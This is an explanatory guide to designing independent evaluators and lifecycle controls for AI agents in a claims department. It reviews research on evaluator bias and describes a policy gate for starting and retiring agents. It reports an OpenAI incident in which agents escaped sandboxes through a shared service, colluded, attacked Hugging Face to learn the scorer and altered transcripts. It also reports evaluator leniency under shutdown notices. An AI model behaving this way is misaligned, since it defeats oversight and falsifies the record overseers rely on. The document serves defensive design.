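The claims department could test how much the stakes affect its evaluator by having it score the same closed claims twice, in separate sessions, and telling it in only one of them that a score below 70 retires the agent. Repeated scoring would show how much scores ordinarily vary between runs. Because the work is identical in both sessions, any difference beyond that variation comes from the evaluator knowing that a low score retires the agent.

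## Does using a different evaluator make the judgement independent?

An evaluator that runs on the same model as agent 7 may favour agent 7's letters. The claims department could instead have the letters scored by a new session of the same model, a different model, a panel, an automatic test or a person. Each option removes some but not all of the errors that the evaluator shares with the agent. The table lists the options by how separate they are from the agent, which may not match their order of accuracy.

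| What scores agent 7's letters | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the conversation where it wrote them | Nothing | The agent's own arguments in the evaluator's input, self-preference, every gap in the model's knowledge |
| The same model, in a fresh session | The influence of the earlier conversation | Self-preference and every gap in knowledge |
| A sibling model from the same developer | Errors peculiar to one model | Family preference, and errors that come from shared training |
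| A model from another developer | Open family ties | Errors common to most models, and hidden ties through training data |
| A panel of models | Most of the effect of any one member's quirks | Errors that most members share |
| An automatic test with no model in it | Any preference for a style of writing | Whatever the test doesn't cover, and its author's mistakes |
| A person | Errors peculiar to models | Taste, fatigue and disagreement between people |

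### The same model in a fresh session

When a model reviews a letter in the same conversation where it wrote the letter, its input still contains its reasons for writing it that way. A fresh session removes those reasons. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how much this helps, using 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. The model that had produced the work searched it for errors. Song measured each review by its F1 score, which combines the share of reported problems that were planted errors with the share of planted errors that the review found.

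Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and single reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session. These results make a fair case against asking a model to check its work repeatedly in one conversation, but they provide little evidence that a fresh session improves on a single check. Song had only transcribed records of these reviews, not the raw output, and excluded one set of unclear origin.

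Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a larger use of the same degree of separation at Anthropic. One agent, the generator, wrote software and another evaluated it, and both ran on Claude. Agents that graded their own work had tended to praise it even when a person could see it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was still lenient, but tuning it to be sceptical proved far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

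To tune the evaluator for web page designs, Rajasekaran wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and gave it examples with detailed scores. For complete applications, the evaluator operated the running program through a browser and failed any stage of the work that fell below a threshold on any criterion. In early runs it reported real faults, then judged them minor and approved the work anyway. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable. Even then the evaluator missed bugs in parts of the program it had not explored thoroughly.

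In the main comparison, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 built one, but its game did not respond to the player's input. The full system, which added a planning agent to the generator and evaluator, built one with a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. Nextpoint's *Article Review*, which summarises commentary on the experiment, puts the two costs at $9 and $200. A later version running on Claude Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for $124. Its evaluator found several faults, including that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. With the newer model, the evaluator was unnecessary on tasks that the generator already did reliably, but it still helped on harder ones.

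This is one engineer's account, and it compares only one program from each arrangement. The fuller arrangement also added the planner and divided the work into stages, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from separating the evaluator. Much of the independence may have come from Rajasekaran, whose judgement was the standard for every correction to the evaluator.

### A sibling or an outsider

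In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how well models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. The tasks included mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge, and all had known solutions. The researchers measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

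For example, suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator accepts 54 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 accepted answers, 77% are correct, so the gain is 17 percentage points. If the evaluator instead accepts 32 of the wrong answers, only 63% of the accepted answers are correct and the gain drops to 3 points. An evaluator that accepts too many wrong answers is therefore of little use, even if it accepts nearly all the right ones.

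Across 21 evaluators, the gain was smallest when models checked themselves, slightly larger when they checked other models in their family, and largest when they checked models from a different family. The models that were best at solving the problems were also more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Self-checking helped less partly because Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, which left less for another check to find. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although both come from Alibaba, so some of their results for different families involve models from the same developer.

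Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested models from other developers on the same 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly better than the original model's 28.6% in a fresh session, but it found partly different errors. In the first run, the original model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews by the original model together found 64 (42.7%).

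The mixed pair of reviews, one by GPT-5.4 and one by the original model, found 82 of the 145 errors. It would have found about 96 if GPT-5.4's chance of finding an error had not depended on whether the original model found it. The outside model therefore added a good deal, but less than a fully independent one would have. GPT-5.4's ability may also explain some of the improvement, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair. Other combinations of runs found fewer errors, as low as 44.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% for pairs of the original model. Software matched the findings to the errors, and it could credit a review for naming the right line without identifying the fault.

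The benefit also depended on the kind of work. On technical tutorials, the outside models scored higher than the original model under every condition, but on code the original model in a fresh session scored highest. Letters to customers are presumably closer to tutorials than to code, which would favour an outside evaluator for the claims department. Outside models also made their own errors. Song attributed about 9% of their false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these were claims that a tool or feature specific to the original model did not exist.

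### When the evaluator supplied the training data

Two models from different developers can still be closely connected. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, and the trained model, or student, picks up some of the other's style. If the model that wrote the text later evaluates the student, it may score the student too highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name.

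The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three larger models then judged the students against each other. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 20%. Gemini picks its own student in the other 60% of its comparisons, so its excess is also 20%. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two excesses, which is 20%.

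The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B as the student. For Llama and Gemini the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero. An evaluator with a score near zero may still be biased. If GPT-4o and Llama both rate the same style highly, neither will favour its own student over the other's, but both could favour these students over a model with a different style.

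The strength of the effect depended on how closely the evaluator was related to the source of the training text:

| Relation between the evaluator and the source of the training text | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the evaluator's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same developer | 2.8% |

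The score rose with the proportion of training text that came from the related model, and no proportion appeared low enough to be safe. The score was much lower, at 5.2%, when the larger models only chose one answer from each pair and the student models learned from those choices.

The evaluators could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so asking an evaluator whether it recognises the writing does not protect against bias. The answers do contain identifiable traces, because a small program trained to find them picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. Telling the evaluator to avoid the bias did not help either. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples worked better. In a test against human judgements, this reduced the imbalance between errors in the related students' favour and errors against them from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

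The claims department would have this problem if it trained its agents on example letters written by its evaluator. It can check its own records for this, but it also needs to ask its suppliers about their training data, because most developers do not disclose it.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Even without such a connection, models from different developers are trained on much of the same public text. If that text describes an outdated rule about flood cover, two unrelated models may both treat the rule as current. The agent then writes a letter based on the old rule, and the evaluator approves it, even though it has no bias towards the agent.

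Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a set of public test results from Stanford, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on a similar list from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

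Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face list and 2.2 on Helm. After allowing for this, the researchers still found that more accurate models had more errors in common. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A company that wanted two independent opinions could have bought these two models believing they were independent.

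It is harder to tell whether shared errors affect an evaluator's scores, because two accurate models will agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer by chance, given their accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

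Nine evaluators then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure the models' true accuracy and their similarity to the evaluators. All nine evaluators gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between marks and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 with accuracy held constant. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). The researchers point out that this does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

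The researchers separately compared 130 models and found that the more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Both studies used models that are now old. If the trend has continued, a company that replaces its agents and its evaluator with the best available models will get better work but less independent checking.

### How many independent votes does a panel have?

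A panel averages the scores of several evaluators, which reduces the effect of any one member's bias. If one of five members gives agent 7 five extra points, the panel's average rises by only one point. Averaging also reduces random errors, but less so when the members tend to make the same errors.

If each of n evaluators has a random error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is r, the variance of the panel's average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. A panel of m fully independent evaluators would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

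m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five evaluators with r = 0.5, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7. If each one is typically off by 6 points, averaging five independent evaluators would reduce the error to 2.7 points, but averaging these five reduces it only to 4.6. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 in this case, no matter how many evaluators are added. The formula also leaves out any constant error. If all five evaluators score polished letters five points too high, their average will be five points too high as well.

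*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine evaluators from seven developers. The evaluators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the most common label counted as correct. The evaluators' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent evaluators. The first five alone would be equivalent to nearly 2.0.

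The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent evaluators with the same accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. On three other tasks the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a company can only identify the best member if it already has the correct answers. Giving more weight to the more accurate members barely helped, and asking the evaluators to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

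Pairs of evaluators from different developers were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same developer, with an average correlation of 0.389 compared with about 0.436. The most closely correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. People also disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the evaluators' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine evaluators were worth only 2.7 independent ones.

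*RoPoLL* (2026) reports similar figures for 13 evaluators that scored written answers, a task closer to scoring letters. The average correlation was 0.49 on two sets of answers and 0.71 on a third, making the 13 equivalent to about 1.9 and 1.4 independent evaluators, respectively. The choice of evaluators can also change the result. In the study of four model families described earlier, Awuni and colleagues found that the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across the families. The claims department should therefore choose its panel before it sees any scores, because it could otherwise unintentionally pick evaluators that give the result it wants, or even do so deliberately.

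### Tests and people

An automatic test is not biased towards any style of writing and gives the same result every time. Code can check that agent 7's proposed payment is within the policy limit and that its letter states the deadline for an appeal, but it cannot judge how well the letter explains a refusal. If a model wrote the test, the test could contain the same misreading of the policy as the agent's work, and it would then pass the mistake every time.

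The results from Lu and colleagues suggest that tests are most useful where an answer is easier to check than to produce. Evaluators helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, some of which, such as Sudoku, are far easier to check than to solve. Checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A claims department has both kinds of work, so it could use code to check arithmetic and deadlines, and use the evaluator for the rest.

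People do not share a model's training, but they disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues had two researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the two agreed on only 66.5%. People's errors also overlap. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, so it may miss habits that some of them share. People can also share models' preference for the familiar. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that human recruiters prefer candidates whose skills resemble their own.

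### When the outside evaluator is weaker

An outside evaluator may be more independent than the agent's own model but worse at evaluating. In Song's experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive model, scored between 24.0% and 27.0%, no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Its findings overlapped less with the original model's than GPT-5.4's did, but this was probably partly because it found fewer errors, so the smaller overlap doesn't necessarily show greater independence.

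The choice also depends on how the company uses the scores. Suppose the agent's own model has a bias of 5 points in the agent's favour and a random error of about 3, while a weaker outside evaluator has no bias but a random error of about 9. A single weekly score is typically off by 5.8 points with the biased evaluator and 9 with the outside one, so a rule that retires an agent after one bad week would work better with the biased evaluator. If the random errors are independent from week to week, they largely cancel out over nine weeks, and the average score is typically off by 3 points with the outside evaluator and 5.1 with the biased one. A rule based on several weeks' scores can therefore use a weaker outside evaluator.

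Averaging does not remove errors that the weaker evaluator repeats. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated models less accurate than the marker, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the marker had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the marker had got wrong. If the claims department's agents are better than its outside evaluator, the evaluator may mark down the best of them every week for the same sound decisions.

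To choose between evaluators, the company needs a sample of letters that people have scored carefully, so that it can compare each evaluator's scores with theirs. Correcting a weak evaluator's bias statistically would not remove the need for human scoring. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when an evaluator is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the human-checked data needed by more than half. If the company would need 1,000 human-scored letters to measure its agents' quality without an evaluator, it would still need at least 500 with such an evaluator.

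## What should the evaluator and the evaluated model be kept from seeing or changing?

After choosing an evaluator, the claims department has to decide what to send it. The record of a closed claim contains agent 7's letter and may also contain the name of the model that wrote it, the agent's earlier scores and a note that a score below 70 leads to retirement. These extra details don't help the evaluator judge whether the letter explains the refusal well, but any of them could change the score. The company also has to decide what agent 7 can access, because an agent that can read or edit the scoring system may be able to raise its score without writing better letters.

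### Hiding the author

Experiments seem to conflict on whether evaluators should know who wrote an answer. In the medical study, adding the authors' names slightly reduced how much evaluators favoured their own answers. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that a label alone can raise or lower a score.

The researchers designed this test so that writing style could not affect the results. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. For each evaluator, the researchers picked 40 pairs, each containing one of its own selections and one by another model that it had rated almost equally without labels. The evaluator then rated every selection twice, once labeled "your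 own selection" and once labeled "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

On a scale from 1 to 7, selections scored 0.43 points higher when labeled "own" than when labeled "other", which is equivalent to about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Who had actually chosen the items made almost no difference. The averages for the two true sources were 4.92 and 4.91 under the "own" label, and 4.50 and 4.48 under the "other" label.

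All ten evaluators scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered the others', and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the others' more. When the researchers repeated the test with written research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 points.

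These results may be compatible with the medical study, where each model's style may have influenced the evaluators before they saw any name. A model may also connect the words "your own" with itself more readily than it connects its product name. Either way, the company loses little by leaving such labels out. They are easy to include by accident, for example when a system asks a model to review and improve its own draft.

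Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested what happens when a system removes the labels. Their agents were debaters, not evaluators. Each answered a question, read another agent's answer and then answered again. When the two answers differed, the agent could switch to the other answer or keep its own. Choi and colleagues model this choice as follows:

P(switch) − P(keep) = [(b − a) + (w_other − w_own)] / T

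Here a is the strength of the agent's belief in its own answer, b is the strength of its belief in the other agent's answer, the two w terms are the weights it gives to the labels, and T is its total belief after the exchange. Suppose a is 3, b is 2 and there is no third answer. If the agent gives the other agent's label a weight of 4 and its own a weight of 1, it switches 60% of the time, even though it initially favoured its own answer. Without labels the weights are equal, say 1 each, and it switches 43% of the time.

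Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels pushed agents towards the other answer in 18 of 20 combinations. On medical questions, Qwen 2.5 32B switched answers 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, it switched 51% of the time and kept its own 49%. It also switched from right to wrong answers 64.3% less often and from wrong to right answers 14.9% less often, so masking prevented some useful corrections along with a larger share of harmful switches.

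Masking did not always balance switching and keeping answers. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from switching more often by 15 percentage points to keeping more often by 16. These are mostly small, older models, and revising one's own answer is a different task from scoring someone else's, so the figures can't be used to predict what masking would do in the claims department.

### How names leak through a pipeline

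The author's name can reach the evaluator by several routes. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, traced them in TRUST, a system under development that grades political statements from A to E for democratic quality. A fact-checking model looks up the claims in a statement. Three "advocates" (one critical, one balanced and one charitable), each running on a different model, then score the statement, and a supervisor model combines their scores. If the scores differ too much, the advocates see each other's scores and reasons and score again.

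The supervisor learns which models the advocates run on because the summaries of their assessments name the models and each advocate's output carries an identifier. This matters most if the supervisor runs on the same model as one of the advocates, which Dietrich considers plausible where a company wants to save money. The advocates receive the fact-checker's model identifier along with its findings and, in later rounds, information about each other.

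Dietrich proposes three changes to the software:

- Remove model names from everything the supervisor receives, so that "Critical Advocate (gemini-2.5-flash)" becomes "Critical Advocate".
- Replace the fact-checker's model identifier with a generic label before its findings go to the advocates.
- Remove model names from the scores and reasons that the advocates exchange.

The system would keep the names in a separate log and match them to the results after the supervisor has decided, so an auditor could still check whether the supervisor had favoured a particular model.

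Dietrich also considered random labels and a shuffled order, but rejected them because the supervisor needs to know each advocate's role. A harsh score is less surprising from the critical advocate than from the charitable one. Dietrich accepts some risk that the supervisor will recognise a model by its writing, but considers it small because the texts are only 100 to 300 words long and the role instructions affect their style more than the choice of model does.

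Dietrich had not tested the proposal in TRUST, but suggests a simple trial in which a model reads the advocates' texts and tries to identify which model wrote each one. If it does no better than chance, Dietrich would take this as support for masking only the names. However, the trial would only show whether a model can identify the author. In the preference leakage experiments, evaluators favoured answers from their own students even though they could not reliably recognise them. It would be more informative to test whether the supervisor still favours an advocate that shares its model once the names are masked.

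Masking also doesn't help when an evaluator misjudges the content. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly identified a contract's term-and-renewal sentence as the main violation. The evaluator marked this as a failure because the agent had not flagged a punctuation fragment. A human expert concluded that the evaluator had treated a cosmetic typo as more important than a three-year commercial commitment.

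### Hiding past dealings and consequences

An evaluator that scores agent 7 every week might keep notes from earlier weeks, and those notes could influence the next score. Dietrich lists past dealings as a risk and cites the peer-preservation research, in which models protected other models more often after friendly dealings than after hostile ones. The claims department can remove this influence by scoring each batch of letters in a new session. If the department still wants to know whether agent 7 keeps making the same mistake, ordinary software can find that in the stored scores.

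The evaluator may also be more lenient if it knows what a low score will lead to. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three open-weight models mark the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In one condition, the evaluators received no information about consequences. In each of the other three, they read a notice that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

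The effect was largest on borderline responses. On one set of prompts, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of these unsafe without a notice and 23.3% after the notice about wide release. The notice about shutdown, which is closest to what happens in the claims department, lowered the figure only to 30.8%. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the evaluator and the notice, but the drops in their detailed results for the same two sets of prompts average only about 1.6 points.

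The researchers also searched the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 produced before its verdicts, using a list of words and phrases related to the consequences. They found none in 4,560 cases, so they saw no sign of the effect in the reasoning.

It's less clear that the consequences themselves caused the leniency. The researchers expected the notice about wide release to make the evaluators stricter, because a mistake would affect millions of people, but on average it also made them more lenient. Any notice about an important evaluation might have had this effect. The study can't rule this out because it didn't test a notice that mentioned no consequences. Either explanation is a reason to keep such notices out of the evaluator's input.

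### Separating the score from its consequence

The claims department can do this by using different programs for the judgement and the consequence. One program removes the agent's number and the model's name from agent 7's letter and attaches a random code. The evaluator receives the letter, the claim, the customer's policy and the scoring criteria, and returns a score of 66 with its reasons. Another program uses the code to record the score under agent 7. The decision rule then retires the agent because 66 is below the threshold of 70. The evaluator never sees the threshold, the other agents' scores or the decision.

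Hiding the threshold might help even if the evaluator isn't biased toward any agent. An evaluator that is shown a threshold of 70 may treat 70 as "acceptable" and give that score to a letter it would otherwise have scored 68. Keeping the threshold out of the scoring also lets the company change it later without changing what the scores mean. Managers considering a threshold of 65 can apply it to last year's scores to see which agents it would have kept.

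The evaluator might still guess what the scores are for, since the company asks for a score out of 100 every week and presumably uses it. The company could mix in old letters that people have already scored, which would make it harder for the evaluator to tell which scores count. These letters would also show whether the evaluator's standards were changing over time.

Withholding information from an evaluator may also cause it to make mistakes. Suppose agent 4 sends a letter three weeks late because a hospital was slow to supply the medical file. An evaluator that sees only the letter and its date may mark agent 4 down for the delay. The company should therefore include the history of the claim and remove only the information about who handled it. This is impossible if agent 4 is the only agent that handles flood claims, because every letter about a flood then identifies it. Removing any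 mention of the flood would prevent the evaluator from checking the letter against the policy, so the company would have to accept the risk, much as Dietrich does with the role labels.

Knowing the stakes can also make an evaluator more careful. A person who knows that a score could end somebody's contract may read the work twice, but an evaluator who doesn't know this has no reason to read one letter more carefully than another. The decision rule can partly make up for this by requesting a second evaluation whenever a score is close to 70.

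### What the evaluated model should not reach

Agent 7 should have no access to the material that determines its score. Reading that material and changing it cause different problems:

| Material | If agent 7 can read it | If agent 7 can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and sampled claims | It can take care over those claims and neglect the rest | It can swap hard claims for easy ones |
| Scoring code | It can write for whatever the code counts | It can raise its own score |
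| Logs | It can learn which actions the system records | The company gets a false account of its work |
| Evaluator's instructions | It can repeat the wording of the criteria without meeting them | It can lower the standard |

There is no good reason to let an agent change any of these. Whether it should be able to read them is less clear-cut, because it needs to know what the company expects. The company can tell agent 7 that a refusal must state the reason and the deadline for an appeal, while withholding the list of sampled claims and the exact instructions to the evaluator. Because the agent doesn't know which claims are in the sample, it has to meet the standard in every letter.

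Permissions on individual files may not be enough if the agents and the scoring system share other services. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed this on a large scale.

### Shared infrastructure in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, and intended each to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with each other, and that about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked,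 not to steal the answers.

Each agent had its own sandbox, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through an internal service that supplied software packages to those sandboxes. METR understood that this service was not designed to isolate its users from one another.

The claims department could have the same weakness. Its twelve agents might have separate accounts but share a document store, a work queue and a folder for temporary files. If the evaluator's instructions are in the same document store, only the store's permissions stop the agents from reading or changing them. The company should list every service that both the agents and the scoring system use, and where possible run separate copies for the scoring system. It should also list what the agents share with each other. If they can exchange work during an evaluation,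 agent 7's score may depend on something agent 9 found, and the company may keep or retire the wrong agent.

After reading public material about ExploitGym, many of the agents at OpenAI also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's version made no such check. OpenAI reports that in many cases this belief kept them working for days after they had the correct answer, with no improvement in their scores. Keeping scoring code secret is therefore no substitute for blocking access to it. An agent that doesn't know how the scoring works may even have more reason to look for the code.

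METR also found that agents in the incident had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the alterations it saw were small, but it could not rule out having missed others. An evaluator that relies on an agent's own record of its work could be scoring a false account, so software that the agent cannot access should record each action as it happens.

Some of the test tasks may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An agent that cannot pass a test by doing the work, and gets no credit for reporting that the test is broken, has an incentive to look for another way to pass. The claims department would create a similar incentive if it failed every letter without a policy number, since some old policies have none.

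The incident does not show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. The main model was an internal research model, and the agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found in tests that using ChatGPT's setup and instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and its transcript analysis relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. But a shared service can connect agents even if they rarely misuse it, so the case for separating the scoring system does not depend on how often they do.

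OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident, but the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. The company has since added isolation so that one compromised service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. It has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning, which had not covered these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

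Monitoring only helps if someone acts on the warnings. One OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July didn't recognise how significant this was. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

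## How can creating, deleting and scaling models be taken out of a model's hands?

Even if the agents could not influence their scores, someone or something must retire agent 7 for its score of 66, start extra agents after a storm and stop them when the backlog clears. With a policy gate, the orchestrator and the decision rule can only request these actions, and a separate program carries out the ones the gate allows.

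### One request from start to finish

After the storm, the orchestrator finds 140 flood claims in the queue and requests an agent that specialises in them. The request has fixed fields: the action (create), the type of agent (flood claims), how long it should run (eight hours) and a reason in ordinary language. The policy gate uses every field except the reason, which goes into the log for people to read.

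The gate identifies the caller by the credential that came with the request, which works like a key card. It ignores any name written in the request, because a subagent could write "orchestrator" there. It then checks that this caller may create agents and that flood-claims agents are on the list of approved types. Next, it checks a registry, the company's record of every agent, to see whether a manager has already paused that type. Finally, it checks the limits and finds that twelve of the sixteen permitted agents are running, so there is room for another.

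The gate passes the request to a lifecycle service, a separate program that holds the only credentials that can start or stop agents. The orchestrator's credentials only let it submit requests, so a start command it issued itself would fail. The gate and the service can add entries to a log but cannot change or remove them, and the agents cannot write to the log at all.

When agent 7 scores 66, the decision rule submits a request to retire it, and the gate looks up the score in the stored results. A faulty decision rule therefore can't retire agent 4, which scored 74, by submitting the wrong score.

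In outline, the gate works like this:

```
handle(request, credential):
    caller = identify(credential)          # not a name in the request
    lock registry
        agent = registry.find_or_propose(request)
        if request.action not in permissions[caller]:            refuse
        if (agent.state, request.action) not in allowed_changes: refuse
        if over_limit(request):                                  refuse
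        if approvals(request) < approvals_needed(request):       hold
        registry.reserve(request)          # count the new agent now
    unlock registry
    log.append(caller, request, "allowed")
    result = lifecycle_service.run(request)    # its own credentials
    log.append(request, result)
    if result is failure: registry.release(request)

# After a refusal, hold or error: unlock, log it, tell the caller, run nothing.
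```

The lock prevents two simultaneous requests from taking the same place. If fifteen agents are running and one place is free, two requests that arrive together could both be approved, leaving the company with seventeen agents. The gate therefore handles one request at a time and reserves the place before it takes the next request. If the lifecycle service then fails to start the agent, the gate has to release the place, or failed starts will gradually use up the department's capacity.

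### A gate already in wide use

Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, has a gate of this kind. When it receives a request to create, change or delete something, it identifies the sender and checks that the sender is allowed to make such requests. Pieces of code called admission controllers then examine the request before Kubernetes stores the change. If any controller refuses, the request fails and the sender gets an error. According to the Kubernetes project, the controllers in version 1.36 are part of the server program, and only the cluster's administrator can configure them.

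Some of the built-in rules would suit agents with little change. One prevents the deletion of three sections of the cluster that the system needs, and the creation of anything in a section that is being removed. Another stops the program that manages each machine from deleting that machine's record or giving the machine labels reserved for administrators. In the claims department, the equivalent rule would stop an agent from deleting its registry entry or relabelling itself as the orchestrator.

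Some controllers can also alter a request, for example by filling in a missing limit on computing resources. Kubernetes warns that users may be confused when they get back something different from what they asked for. A model could be confused in the same way. If the orchestrator requests six agents and the gate quietly starts only four, the orchestrator may still divide the work into six parts, leaving two with no agent to do them. The gate should either refuse the request and give the limit, or report how many agents it started.

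A gate also needs a rule for what happens when one of its checks is unavailable. One optional Kubernetes controller checks with an outside service before letting a packaged program run. Its response to a failure of that service is configurable, but a company that copied the sample configuration in the documentation would let programs run unchecked during a failure. The sample also stores approvals for 50 seconds, so a withdrawn approval could still work for a short time. Both settings conflict with Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which require a system to refuse access when it gets no answer and to check every access afresh.

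The same controller lets a request include a note, such as the ticket number for an emergency exception, but Kubernetes does not check whether the note is true, so the outside service would have to look up the ticket itself. Admission controllers also cannot block requests that only read data, so keeping agent 7 from seeing the evaluator's instructions requires a separate permission.

### Which changes of state are allowed

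The gate can check an agent's current state only if the company has defined the possible states and the allowed changes between them. The table gives one set of rules for the claims department. The gate refuses any change that isn't listed.

| From | To | Who may request it | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Running | Orchestrator or manager | Approved type, free place, expiry time |
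| Proposed | Deleted | Orchestrator or manager | The agent has never run |
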